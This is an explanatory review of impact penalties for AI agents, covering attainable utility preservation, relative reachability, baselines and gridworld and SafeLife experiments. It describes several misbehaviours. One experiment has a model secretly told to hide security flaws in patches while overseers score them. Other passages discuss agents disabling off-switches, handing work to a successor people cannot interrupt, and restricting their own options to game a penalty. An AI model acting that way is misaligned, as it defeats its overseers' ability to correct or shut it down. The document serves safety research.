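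An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. Those two worlds test whether a penalty introduces new harm. Of the three worlds, only the box world tests whether a penalty prevents harm that the task reward encourages.

This program would be impractical for larger worlds because it stores a value for every ordered pair of states, or 100 million values for a world with 10,000 states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a sample of representative states, or giving partial credit for reaching a state that resembles the target. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) notes that relative reachability requires known dynamics. It used the undiscounted version with no-ops as a comparison for a different method. If designers know the dynamics, they can compute reachability without waiting for the agent to discover routes, so the penalty no longer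 depends on what the agent has tried.

### Learning the auxiliary values on the job

The basic version of AUP has no simulator. Turner and colleagues call it Model-free AUP. It keeps a table of Q-values for each auxiliary reward and looks up the outcome of a pause in the column for the no-op. After every step from s to s′, it updates all the tables by the same rule:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α · [Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

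where Rᵢ is auxiliary reward i and α is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that one update corrects. The penalised Q-function has its own table and its own update, in which the reward is the task reward minus the penalty computed from the current auxiliary tables.

This is off-policy learning, in which the agent learns about one policy while following another. The agent's behavior doesn't affect the limit that each Qᵢ approaches, because every update assumes that the next action will be the best one for auxiliary reward i. But after a finite number of updates, the agent's behavior determines which cells are more out of date than others.

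Suppose the charger is back in the corridor, all values start at 0 and α is 1. On its first walk to the charger, the robot learns that moving right from the middle square is worth 1. On its second, it learns that moving right from the left-hand square is worth 0.9. If it hasn't paused on the left-hand square since then, the value for pausing there is still 0, so the penalty for moving right is 0.9 instead of 0.09. Resuming a policy of staying put gave the same penalty earlier, but here a single pause corrects it by setting the value of pausing to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

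Other errors can sustain themselves. Suppose a robot stands at a door and earns a task reward of 1 for going through. The auxiliary reward is 1 per step on either side, so staying and going through both have an auxiliary value of 10, and the correct penalty is 0. The robot has learned the value of staying. But it has gone through the door only once, before it had learned anything about the other side, so it recorded a value of 1 for going through. The estimated penalty is therefore 9. With a weight of 0.2 and no division by SCALE, going through appears to be worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. A robot that always takes the action that looks best will now stay where it is and never correct its estimate.

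Turner and colleagues guarded against this by having the agent act at random for the first 4,000 episodes. An episode lasts at most 20 steps, so the agent took up to 80,000 random steps in worlds with dozens of states and five actions. In the remaining 2,000 episodes, it took the best action under the penalised Q-function 80 per cent of the time, so the penalty could influence the agent's experience only in these episodes.

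Their convergence theorem has stricter conditions. The agent must keep trying every action in every state forever, while its policy becomes greedy in the limit. The learning rates must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as when the n-th update of a cell uses α = 1/n. The proof also shows that with 30 auxiliary rewards, where the penalty combines 60 auxiliary value estimates, the penalty is accurate to within ε if each estimate is accurate to within ε/60.

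The experiments used α = 1 throughout, which violates the condition on the squared learning rates. This is harmless in a deterministic gridworld, because one new observation is as informative as any number of old ones. In a stochastic environment, an agent with α = 1 would retain only the latest outcome, so its estimates would never converge.

In the crate world, where the agent has to avoid pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, performance was best at a discount factor of about 0.996. It fell as the factor approached 1, because the auxiliary values took more samples to learn over a longer horizon. With low factors, the values depended so much on the agent's immediate surroundings that ordinary movement incurred a large penalty.

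### Nine steps of waiting

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a human. Model-free AUP achieved the best outcome in four of them. It failed with the off-switch because pausing and then following the best auxiliary policy hardly differs from disabling the switch immediately.

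The version that passed all five tests plans nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. It uses the same model to simulate no-ops up to the ninth time step, and at that point looks up the auxiliary values in the tables that Model-free AUP had learned. The planner's choices don't affect those tables, and any errors in them come from the exploration of the Model-free AUP agent, which had already finished training.

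The rollout doesn't capture what happens after the ninth step. If a vase would break on the twelfth, it is still whole when the program looks up the values, and the best auxiliary policy may prevent the break. Turner and colleagues report that the length of the rollout made no difference as long as it covered the relevant interaction. That was easy in these worlds because the off-switch takes effect after two steps.

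They also changed one design choice at a time. With the starting state as its baseline, the planner stopped the pallet and disabled the off-switch. With inaction since the start as its baseline, it put the vase back on the belt. When it counted only losses, it disabled the off-switch. Relative reachability, run with inaction since the start and counting only losses, failed both the vase and off-switch tests. They expect, but did not test, that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and absolute differences. That would make those two choices more important than the choice between reachability and attainable utility.

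*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a dissertation that includes the gridworld study, suggests a way to set the penalty weight λ without a hidden performance score. Designers start with a high λ and lower it until the agent starts to do something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not conservative enough. However, they have to judge usefulness with auxiliary values that may still be wrong. In the door example, lowering λ below 1/9 would get the robot through the door and so correct the estimate, but the designers would have chosen that weight to suit the wrong estimate.

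### A version that learns mostly under its own penalty

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* also compares Qᵢ(s, a) with Qᵢ(s, ∅) for 30 random auxiliary rewards, and penalises only losses. It learns the values online from the acting agent's own moves, replacing the Q-learning update with one that keeps the larger of the old value and the new estimate, much as Krakovna and colleagues did for attainable utility.

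The agent acts entirely at random for the first 500 of its 10,000 training episodes. The share of random actions then falls steadily to 1 per cent, where it stays for the last 500 episodes. Halfway through training, the penalised policy chooses about half of the actions, so it has much more influence on which auxiliary values are up to date than it did under Turner and colleagues' schedule. The door example would still apply, because an underestimated value on the far side of the door counts as a loss.

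The test worlds are small and only the agent moves in them, which is the setting where this update works best. In the simplest one, a vat stands between the agent and its goal, and the penalty raised the share of vats that survived from 4 to 99.5 per cent. In a second layout, the share rose only from 50 to 67 per cent. When the vat had a person trapped inside, the penalty also reduced the share of cases in which the agent freed the person, from 98.7 to 0.3 per cent. Adding a second term, which rewards the agent for improving the person's auxiliary values, raised the rescue rate to 99.8 per cent.

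### A frozen network in SafeLife

Tables are impractical in a world with billions of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents such a world as a benchmark that grades agents on both reward and side effects. The world is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbors they have. The agent walks around the grid, creating or destroying cells for reward. Green cells earn it nothing, and disturbing them counts as a side effect.

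*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applies AUP to SafeLife in three stages. In the first, the agent moves at random for 100,000 steps while the program records its observations and trains an encoder on them. The encoder is a neural network that compresses each observation into a single number, which serves as the only auxiliary reward. In the second stage, an auxiliary policy trains for 1 million steps to collect this reward, and a network learns its Q-values. In the third, the designers freeze that network and train a new agent for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the penalty. The penalty weight rises from 0.001 to 0.1 during this stage so the agent learns the task before the penalty becomes severe.

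AUP's definition uses the optimal Q-function for the auxiliary reward, and Turner and colleagues describe their learned Q-function as a "stand-in". They trained this stand-in with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that learns from the actions its current policy takes. It therefore estimates the auxiliary reward the agent would collect if it took one action and then followed the learned auxiliary policy, including its mistakes, rather than the optimal policy. So the simulated agent in SafeLife does nothing for one step and then follows a fixed, imperfect policy for the auxiliary reward.

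The designers can still fill in the penalty table before the penalised agent starts to train, so the design isn't circular. The freeze matters more here than it would with Q-learning. If a programmer kept the on-policy method but saved computing time by estimating the auxiliary values from the penalised agent's own experience, the network would learn how much auxiliary reward the penalised policy collects. The penalty would then become P_π, with its multiple solutions. Turner and colleagues suggest off-policy learning as a way to train the auxiliary values and the agent at the same time, which would avoid this problem.

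The paper's text describes a single pass through the two training phases, but its printed algorithm puts both inside an outer loop. A program that followed the algorithm literally would go back to training the auxiliary policy after the penalised agent had finished. Even then, the auxiliary policy gathers its own experience, so it would not depend on the penalised agent's policy.

A frozen network learned only from the states that the auxiliary policy visited. The penalised agent may spend its time in other states, where the network's output is unreliable and later experience does not correct its errors. For the one task with random events, the designers trained the encoder and the auxiliary network on levels with and without those events, which widened the range of states covered in training.

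SafeLife also has effects that take many steps to appear. The program has no inaction rollouts to catch them, so it relies on the auxiliary values to reflect what will happen later. With a discount factor of 0.97, a change in reward 100 steps away has about 5 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, while the average episode on one task lasted 472 steps for the unpenalised agent and about 780 for the penalised one. The no-op can also cause disruption. Cells next to the agent neither appear nor die, so an agent disrupts a moving pattern by standing beside it. Pausing there incurs no penalty because it matches the baseline.

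The benchmark measures side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of the episode with those in a world that evolved naturally for the same number of steps, so its measure doesn't have these gaps. The designers therefore trained the agent with a stepwise comparison but tested it against what amounts to inaction since the start.

| Task | Side effects, compared with the unpenalised PPO agent | Reward, compared with the same agent |
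|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with random spawning of cells | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The best figure comes from the task on which Turner and colleagues tuned their settings. When they ran the same default configuration on that task with newly generated sets of levels, it caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalised agent and earned 98 per cent of the reward. So the result varies a good deal with the levels generated. In the main comparison, they tested the agents on the same eight levels used for training. When each episode used a new level, side effects increased, though every AUP configuration they tried still had fewer than the unpenalised agent.

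A simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state had fewer side effects but earned less reward than AUP on the harder building task and on the removal task, where nothing changes by itself. With random spawning, it usually earned no reward. As in the smaller gridworlds, a starting-state baseline is adequate until the world begins to change without the agent.

One auxiliary reward worked well, but four and eight worked badly, whereas in the gridworlds a larger number had reduced side effects. Turner and colleagues did not expect this and don't have an explanation. They found that auxiliary rewards based on encodings with more numbers were harder to learn and were generally associated with more side effects, which suggests that the quality of the learned values limits the method. Each run took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 for the unpenalised agent.

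### Scores from overseers

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's formula and change nearly everything that goes into it. Their method works on an agent that has already been trained. Each time the agent proposes several actions, a set of overseers scores them, and the program picks the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λₜ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

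where U is the agent's own rating of the action, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. The overseers can be smaller AI models or any other source of numbers. There is no rollout and, in the main experiments, no Q-function. A later effect of an action enters the penalty only if an overseer foresees it and marks the action accordingly.

The weight λₜ changes after every decision, by

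λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η · (ℓₜ − α)

where ℓₜ is the harm just observed, between 0 and 1, α is the rate of harm that the designers will tolerate, and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm can't exceed α by more than an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. They assume that the baseline action is harmless and that every other action gets a different score from at least one overseer. If all the overseers gave a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, no weight would be large enough to block it.

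Their largest experiment used 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the designers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch using ten calls. The baseline was Sonnet's own lowest-effort patch, written in one to four turns.

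In this case the baseline is the agent's own behavior. The penalty avoids circularity only because nobody trains the agent on the penalised score. If designers did, the low-effort patch would change as the agent learned, and so would the penalty. The guarantee also depends on the designers never having asked for a flaw in the low-effort patch. An agent that hid flaws whenever it could would put them in the baseline too, and the penalty would then steer the program towards a flawed patch.

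*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes between the side-effects literature, which uses a baseline as a reference point for measuring change, and other research that uses one as a standard for judging how well an agent performs. AUP's no-op only has to be a point of comparison, but Overman and Bayati also need their baseline to be a safe fallback.

The program deployed a flawed patch in 5.0 per cent of cases with a target of 5 per cent, and in 9.7 per cent with a target of 10 per cent. Always choosing the most thorough patch led to a flawed deployment in 55 per cent of cases, but it also solved more issues. At the 5 per cent target, 14.3 per cent of the chosen patches solved their issue, compared with 29 per cent of the most thorough patches and 12 per cent of the low-effort ones.

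Overman and Bayati also tried four ways of choosing the baseline patch, and the rate of flawed patches stayed between 9.8 and 11.1 per cent for a target of 10. The controller adjusts λ until the rate is near the target, so this result shows that the controller works with each baseline, but not that the program picks the same patches. One of the four rules is circular. It defines the baseline as the candidate with the lowest penalty, but the penalty measures distance from the baseline. Any candidate has a penalty of zero once it is the baseline, so every candidate satisfies the rule as written.

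The second experiment used text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which have no "do nothing" action. The baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. The same AI model that played the game counted these violations in separate calls. In one game the share of violations fell from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent at a target of 10, and the reward fell from 54 to 49.

Only the third experiment, a gridworld with eight species that the agent can harm, uses AUP's original components. The baseline action is to stay put, and the overseers are optimal Q-functions computed from the known dynamics. Neither depends on what the agent does. Because the number of animals changes with the seasons, a fixed penalty weight is sometimes too low and sometimes too high. In summer, the agent with a fixed weight did more harm than the one with an adjustable weight (88 against 61) and spent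 longer waiting. In winter, it did less harm (19 against 55) but visited fewer squares (19 against 36).

### Fixing the continuation in a contract or a simulator

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes to charge an agent for each consequential action much as an insurer would. The charge is the risk of the action minus the risk of a safe default, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. In both cases, a fixed policy π⁺ takes over afterwards. Chen makes π⁺ an explicit part of the definition and says the charge has no definite value until π⁺ is specified. The contract also fixes the safe defaults beforehand, so an operator can't pick a default that makes the charge look small.

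The values can come from a simulator, a learned model of the world, or records of past behavior. Records depend most on agents' behavior, because they cover only what agents have done before. In practice, the program uses an upper estimate of each charge and blocks any action whose estimate exceeds the remaining budget. The agent then adapts to these estimates, and Chen points out that this generally invalidates the estimates' standard statistical guarantee, which assumes that future cases resemble those used for calibration. Chen recommends methods that recalibrate as the agent acts.

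In *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, Chen, Wang and Li (2026) train a network to predict how the consequences of one action differ from those of another. To get the training data, they copy the state of a physics simulator once for each possible first action and run every copy for 12 steps. All copies receive the same random disturbances and the same randomly drawn later actions, so any difference between two copies must come from the first action. This solves a problem that impact penalties have in random worlds, although the paper doesn't penalise impact. Its sets of actions include applying no force, so the results include the difference between acting and pausing.

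The random continuation policy is fixed, so the baseline doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. But the policy has no skill, so a vase that a competent agent would rescue might well break in the simulation, and one that a competent agent would leave alone might break too. At the discount factor of 0.95 that Chen and colleagues used, the 12-step limit cuts off 54 per cent of the weight of an unlimited future.

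### The implementations compared

| Implementation | Outcome of the pause | Values after it | Dependence on the agent's own behavior | What it cuts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues, gridworlds | Perfect simulator | Reachability from recorded moves | Which routes the agent has found | Chance events |
| Turner and colleagues, Model-free AUP | Learned from the agent's own pauses | Q-learning with the best next action | Which values are up to date | Delayed effects that the best auxiliary policy would undo |
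| Turner and colleagues, planning version | Perfect simulator, no-ops to step 9 | Tables from Model-free AUP | None on the planner, some on the earlier agent's exploration | Waiting beyond step 9 |
| *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* | Learned from the agent's own pauses | Highest estimate so far | Which values are up to date, with less random exploration | Chance events and gains |
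| Turner and colleagues, SafeLife | Frozen network | Learned auxiliary policy | None in the values, but the agent may enter states the network doesn't know | Most effects beyond about 100 steps |
| Overman and Bayati, software patches | The agent's own low-effort patch | Overseers' scores | The baseline patch itself | Effects that the overseers don't foresee |
| Overman and Bayati, gridworld | Staying put | Optimal Q-values from known dynamics | None | Waiting beyond one step |
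| Chen, insurance charges | Safe default in a contract | Fixed policy, with values from a simulator, model or records | Coverage of the records, and adaptation to the estimates | Losses after the end of the contract period |
| Chen and colleagues, paired simulations | Copied simulator state | Random actions for 12 steps | None | Everything after step 12 |

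## What goes wrong if the simulated agent never resumes?

If the simulated agent does nothing forever, designers can fill in the whole penalty table before training. But the penalties are then based on a world in which the agent stops work and never starts again. This is harmless if the agent is a robot standing next to a vase, but if the agent is driving a car, the simulated car crashes.

### The winding road

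In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a driver who spills coffee in a car on a winding road incurs no penalty. If the driver had done nothing, the car would have crashed and spilled the coffee anyway.

Suppose a driver who lets go of the wheel for one step can still recover, but letting go for two steps in a row sends the car off the road and spills the coffee. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that ends with the coffee in the cup, and the discount factor is 0.9, so coffee that never spills is worth 10. If the driver lets go now and never resumes, the coffee lasts one step and is worth 1. If the driver steers once and then lets go, it lasts two steps and is worth 1.9. If the driver spills it now, it is worth 0. The unweighted penalties are:

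| What the simulated driver does after the first step | Penalty for steering | Penalty for spilling the coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, forever | 0.9 | 1 |
| Drives as well as possible | 0 | 10 |

With permanent inaction, the penalty for spilling the coffee is 1, a tenth of what it should be. The penalty for steering is 0.9, and the driver has to steer at every step, so the discounted total for careful driving is 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. A driver who spills the coffee is penalized only once, because neither rollout has any coffee left to spill after that. The driver therefore has a reason to spill the coffee, since doing so leads to a lower total penalty than driving carefully.

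*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) prefers the stepwise baseline partly because it avoids penalizing one action's effects several times. Here, though, the driver is penalized at every step for the same outcome, the car still being on the road. If the penalty counts only losses, as in that paper, steering carries no penalty, but spilling the coffee still carries a penalty of 1 instead of 10.

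Resuming doesn't help on a bend so sharp that a single lapse causes a crash. AUP's simulated driver would pause once, crash, and be unable to continue driving. Steering would then receive a penalty of 10, while spilling the coffee would receive none.

Lindner and colleagues consider the stepwise baseline especially risky for tasks like motorway driving, because the agent's simulated inaction begins in a moving car. A baseline that simulates inaction from the start usually involves a parked car instead, but if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed, the car crashes under that baseline too. Naiff and Goel extend the objection to any task that requires a sequence of actions and would cause harm if suddenly interrupted. It is also unclear in many real settings what "doing nothing" would be, as Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021).

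### Plans that do harm if the agent abandons them

*Towards a New Impact Measure* describes a similar problem with an agent that crosses a dog's path. The simulated agent would have stopped in front of the dog, so the real agent avoided the penalty by waiting to cross until late in its plan, when the simulation had too few steps left to include the collision.

Here the loophole only causes a delay, but an agent could also use it to do harm. Turner lists as one of the proposal's flaws that the penalty covers less of the long term as the planning period nears its end. An agent that can put off a harmless crossing can also put off an action whose harm appears after the period ends. Turner tentatively suggested that people commit in advance to shutting down any agent that idles for a long time and then acts, but he left open how far to trust this remedy.

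Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The simulated agent takes off but cannot prepare to land, so the jump looks worse than it is. A commenter on Turner's proposal raised the case of an agent building a nuclear reactor. The agent would incur a larger penalty if it built the dangerous parts before the safety features than if it built them in the opposite order, although the finished reactor would be the same. Turner replied that this seems necessary for people to be able to shut the agent down safely. If they might switch it off halfway through, they would want the safety features already in place.

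That answer works well for the reactor, because the agent can reorder the work. A driver can't reorder the turns of the wheel to make the car safe to abandon at every moment. Turner suggested that an agent with a driving task could instead build a self-driving car and start it with a single action. The commenter pointed out that people would find this successor harder to interrupt than the original agent. The penalty would then have led the agent to hand the driving to a machine that keeps running when people switch the agent off. Turner had already asked whether it would be a problem in practice that an agent's operations can continue after the agent itself stops.

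Turner defended long waits by arguing that they make the agent safe to shut down at any moment. A car on a motorway is not safe to switch off, so by this standard a large penalty for setting it in motion is correct. If a penalty treats a half-finished plan as harmless because the agent will finish it, it cannot also guarantee that stopping the agent halfway is harmless. Turner left open whether some version of the penalty could allow plans with harmful beginnings and still keep the agent safe to shut down. In the motorway case, that is possible only if shutdown means something gentler than doing nothing.

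### The open door and the red light

Permanent inaction also causes trouble after the agent has set a delayed effect in motion. In the earlier front door example, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and afterwards has no reason to close it. In Krakovna's version, a car accelerates towards its destination and will run a red light and hit a pedestrian if the driver does nothing more. The inaction rollout includes the collision, so the agent is penalized for it when it accelerates, even if it is going to brake in time. One step later the collision is the default outcome, so running the light adds no penalty, but braking probably does because it changes what would have happened.

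If the baseline assumes the agent has been inactive since the start, the car stays parked and the pedestrian lives, so the agent has a reason to brake. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues (2020) recommend running the baseline from the beginning of the episode.

### The future-task method

The paper starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same world. At each step, the current task is assumed to end with probability 1 − γ, and an unknown new task begins in whatever state the agent has left behind. Each future task i consists of reaching one goal state, for a reward of 1. The agent receives an extra reward for remaining able to do these tasks:

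r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

Here Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps that the best policy for task i takes to reach its goal from s. F(i) is the probability of drawing task i, and it is the same for every goal state. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, and β sets how much future tasks matter. An agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for every future task that needs the vase.

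In a world that changes by itself, this reward gives the agent an incentive to interfere. Suppose state 0 turns into state 1 by default, with no way back, but the agent can hold the world in state 0. Holding it there keeps both goals reachable, and earns more reward than letting it change whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1). With γ = 0.99, this is true unless the second goal is at least 100 times as likely as the first.

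To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add a reference agent. It follows the baseline policy from the start of the episode for as many steps as the real agent has taken, and ends up in state s′. Two simulated agents then head for the same goal, one from s and one from s′, and the reward arrives only when both have reached it. The last factor in the formula becomes

E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

In the two-state world, the reference agent is in state 1 and can never return to state 0. The real agent therefore earns nothing for keeping state 0 reachable, and keeping the world in state 0 only delays reaching state 1. The paper proves that in deterministic worlds no policy can earn more of this reward than the baseline policy. In these worlds, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

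The method isn't circular, because neither simulated agent uses the penalised policy. The reference agent does nothing up to the present, and from then on both agents follow the best policy for the future task. Designers could therefore fill in the table in advance, provided it includes the time step.

The method also handles the open door without an inaction rollout. While the vase is whole, a simulated agent could still protect it, so the real agent has lost nothing. In the baseline world the door stayed shut, so once the wind breaks the vase, the real world falls short of the baseline at that step and every later one. The agent avoids this loss by closing the door.

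### What the experiments tested

Krakovna and colleagues ran Q-learning agents in five gridworlds. In the sushi restaurant, the undesired behavior was taking the dish. In the other four, it was breaking a vase on the shortest path, pushing a box into a corner, or pushing two or three boxes into irreversible positions while collecting coins. The table gives the average number of undesired behaviors per episode over the last 1,000 episodes.

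| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
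| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact version ran out of memory with three boxes because it stores a value for each pair of states. The network estimates these values instead. It avoided side effects less reliably, but in the three-box world it still caused about a third as many as the agent with no extra reward. Both versions sampled ten future tasks at a time. They learned the baseline from the agent's own no-ops and predicted no change in states where the agent had not yet tried one. An exact model of the no-op gave similar results in these worlds.

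The researchers chose β more realistically than in the 2018 experiments, where they used a hidden performance score. Here they took the highest β at which the agent still earned the full task reward, or at least 90 per cent of it for the network. Designers could apply this rule without a measure of side effects.

The experiments show that a baseline removes the incentive to interfere, but they don't compare a baseline from the start with a stepwise one. Every agent with a baseline used one from the start, and none of the five worlds contains a delayed effect that the agent could cancel. The advice to start at the beginning rests on the door example. The reasoning there is sound, but it doesn't show how often such cases come up compared with cases where the advice does harm.

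### The trade-off between baselines

The harm comes from offsetting, such as putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt. The 2020 future-task paper relies on a task reward that continues for as long as the vase is intact to outweigh the incentive to offset. Krakovna told the AXRP podcast that the conveyor-belt test still points to an important concept, but that the paper reflects a change of view.

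For designers who cannot write such a reward, Krakovna proposed a hybrid in 2020 whose baseline is inaction since the agent last received a task reward. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, it receives a reward and the baseline restarts with the vase on the floor, so putting it back no longer reduces the penalty. The agent that goes shopping receives no reward until it reaches the shop. Its baseline is still a house with the door shut, so it has a reason to close the door. The hybrid also avoids circularity, because the time of the last reward is in the past.

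The hybrid needs rewards to be rare. If the agent earns a little for every step towards the shop, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise one. Effects that appear after a restart would also escape the penalty, so Krakovna would add inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. The simulated agent never resumes in these rollouts, but they start only at those moments.

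Naiff and Goel describe another compromise, in which the agent chooses a whole policy for the next τ steps and designers compare its result with that of τ steps of inaction. An agent that opens and closes the door within this window receives no penalty for the vase. It may also put a rescued vase back within the window, though Naiff and Goel think offsetting over so short a time may be tolerable. The penalty also excludes effects that appear after the window. The comparison depends on the agent's own policy, but the agent then carries out that policy, so designers can avoid the circularity by penalizing the state it actually reaches.

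Long simulations also create problems. *SafeLife 1.0* notes that a baseline from the start requires a full simulation and that a single baseline state isn't suitable for chaotic worlds, where a small disturbance soon has large effects. The benchmark therefore compares distributions, each estimated from 1,000 successive states. Lindner and colleagues expect chaos to cause trouble for the stepwise baseline as well. If every movement leads to different weather, every movement incurs a large penalty. Lowering the penalty's weight so that the agent can move may also make the penalty too weak to deter real harm.

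### A reference policy that can drive

All these baselines assume that the simulated agent does nothing at some point. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that following the road would be a better baseline for the car. If the simulated driver follows the road instead of pausing, and keeps following it afterwards, the penalty is 0 for steering and 10 for spilling the coffee, even on the sharpest bend. In the simulation, an agent that has jumped could land, and one that is crossing the dog's path could step off it.

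The policy is hard to write. "Follow the road" is specific to driving, and Krakovna and colleagues found it hard to see how to define such a reference independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design the policies, but warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. They describe finding safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that must be solved before impact penalties can be used there.

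Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) want it to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, so that the agent isn't penalized for events it did not cause. Doing nothing can serve both purposes for a parked robot, but it serves neither very well for a car on the road, because the car would crash, which is unsafe and not what normally happens to cars.

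A human could supply the reference behavior. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes Kosoy's proposal for agents that can hand over any decision to a human. The proposal's baseline is the expected performance of an agent that hands over every decision. Designers could use the same policy in the baseline for an impact penalty, so that a human would be driving in the simulation.

With a competent reference policy as the baseline, a low penalty means that people can safely hand control to that policy, but not necessarily that they can safely cut the power. Designers can therefore make the stop button hand control to the reference policy, so that the car brakes gently and stays in its lane. People can then safely interrupt the motorway drive, provided that the fallback works.

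The penalty can also be too small for harm that the reference policy would do itself. This can happen with the simpler trained policy Turner suggests, if that policy learns from the task reward alone. In the example where a robot earns 1 for breaking a vase, such a policy breaks it at once, which makes the penalty so small that the real agent breaks it too. But the designers fix the reference policy before training the agent, so they can first watch what that policy does to vases.

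### Updating the reference

A fixed reference policy goes out of date as roads change, and one that learned the old layout may drive into a new barrier. Designers can retrain it on new recordings of human drivers without creating a circular dependence on the agent's own policy, as long as those drivers don't adapt to the agent. Data from the agent's own driving is cheaper to collect, but training on it brings back the circular dependence.

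Suppose designers update the reference after each round of training to a blend of 99 per cent of the old reference and 1 per cent of the agent's new policy. Between updates, the robot with the vase faces an ordinary task with a fixed penalty. But if the reference starts out breaking the vase with probability 0.12 per step, which is above the threshold of 1/9, the agent learns to break it, and each update makes the reference more likely to break it too. After about 450 updates, the reference breaks the vase with probability 0.99. If it starts at 0.10, it drifts towards never breaking the vase. The same two outcomes occur when the simulated agent resumes the current policy, but the slower change here gives designers time to notice the drift.

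People's expectations can drift in a similar way. In an online discussion of what makes an action feel impactful, one commenter proposed comparing the action with what people expected the agent to do. Normal driving then has almost no impact, while falling asleep at the wheel has a large one. This fits intuition better than comparing the action with a world where every other driver is comatose. But people who live with a robot that often breaks vases will come to expect that, and another broken vase will count for less.

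Lindner and colleagues would use the agent's current policy in the rollout that follows its action, so that the jumping agent can land, but keep inaction in the baseline rollout. This design is also circular, and in the vase example it behaves worse than resuming the policy in both rollouts. Leaving the vase alone forever is worth 10 in auxiliary reward. If the robot's current policy is to break the vase at once, pausing now preserves it for only one step, which is worth 1. The weighted penalty for pausing is therefore 0.2 × (10 − 1) = 1.8, and the robot incurs it at every step it pauses. Breaking the vase incurs a single penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and earns a reward of 1, for a total of −1.

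So the robot breaks the vase to stop being penalized for being about to break it. This policy is self-consistent at every penalty weight, because a larger weight also increases the penalty for pausing. At a weight of 0.2, retraining leads to this policy from any starting policy that breaks the vase with a probability above about 0.006 per step. A robot that had learned to leave the vase alone would receive no penalty for pausing and would score 0.

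## What if the agent can restrict its own future behaviour?

Attainable utility is the most auxiliary reward an agent could collect if it tried. The figure comes from a simulated agent that can do only what the real agent would be able to do. Since the real agent's actions affect what it can do later, it can influence the measurement even in designs that pass the test for circularity.

### What the agent could do and what it does

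Write Π(s) for the set of policies open to the agent in state s, and V_R^π(s) for the auxiliary reward R it collects from s under policy π. Attainable utility is then

V\*_R(s) = max over π in Π(s) of V_R^π(s)

Suppose an agent can follow either of two policies, worth 10 and 4 in auxiliary reward, and will follow the second regardless. Its attainable utility is 10, the higher of the two. If the first policy becomes unavailable, attainable utility falls to 4, even though the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

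Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains the general problem. Because the penalty depends on what the agent could do later, an agent that can restrict its later actions can lower the penalty without reducing its impact. The penalty then limits only what the agent does, not what it has the power to do.

The auxiliary rewards are a sample of the goals an agent could pursue. Designers hope that an agent able to collect more of 30 arbitrary rewards has gained something useful for almost any purpose, such as money or access, so they treat a change in attainable utility as evidence of a change in power. An agent that permanently gives up a dangerous ability is safer, and the penalty should reflect that. But if the agent gives up only the pursuit of the listed rewards, its attainable utility falls just as far even though it keeps its power.

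An agent that would give up reward to constrain its later choices is time-inconsistent. This also concerns Armstrong because, as *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* points out, the environment can extract reward from such an agent and give it nothing in return.

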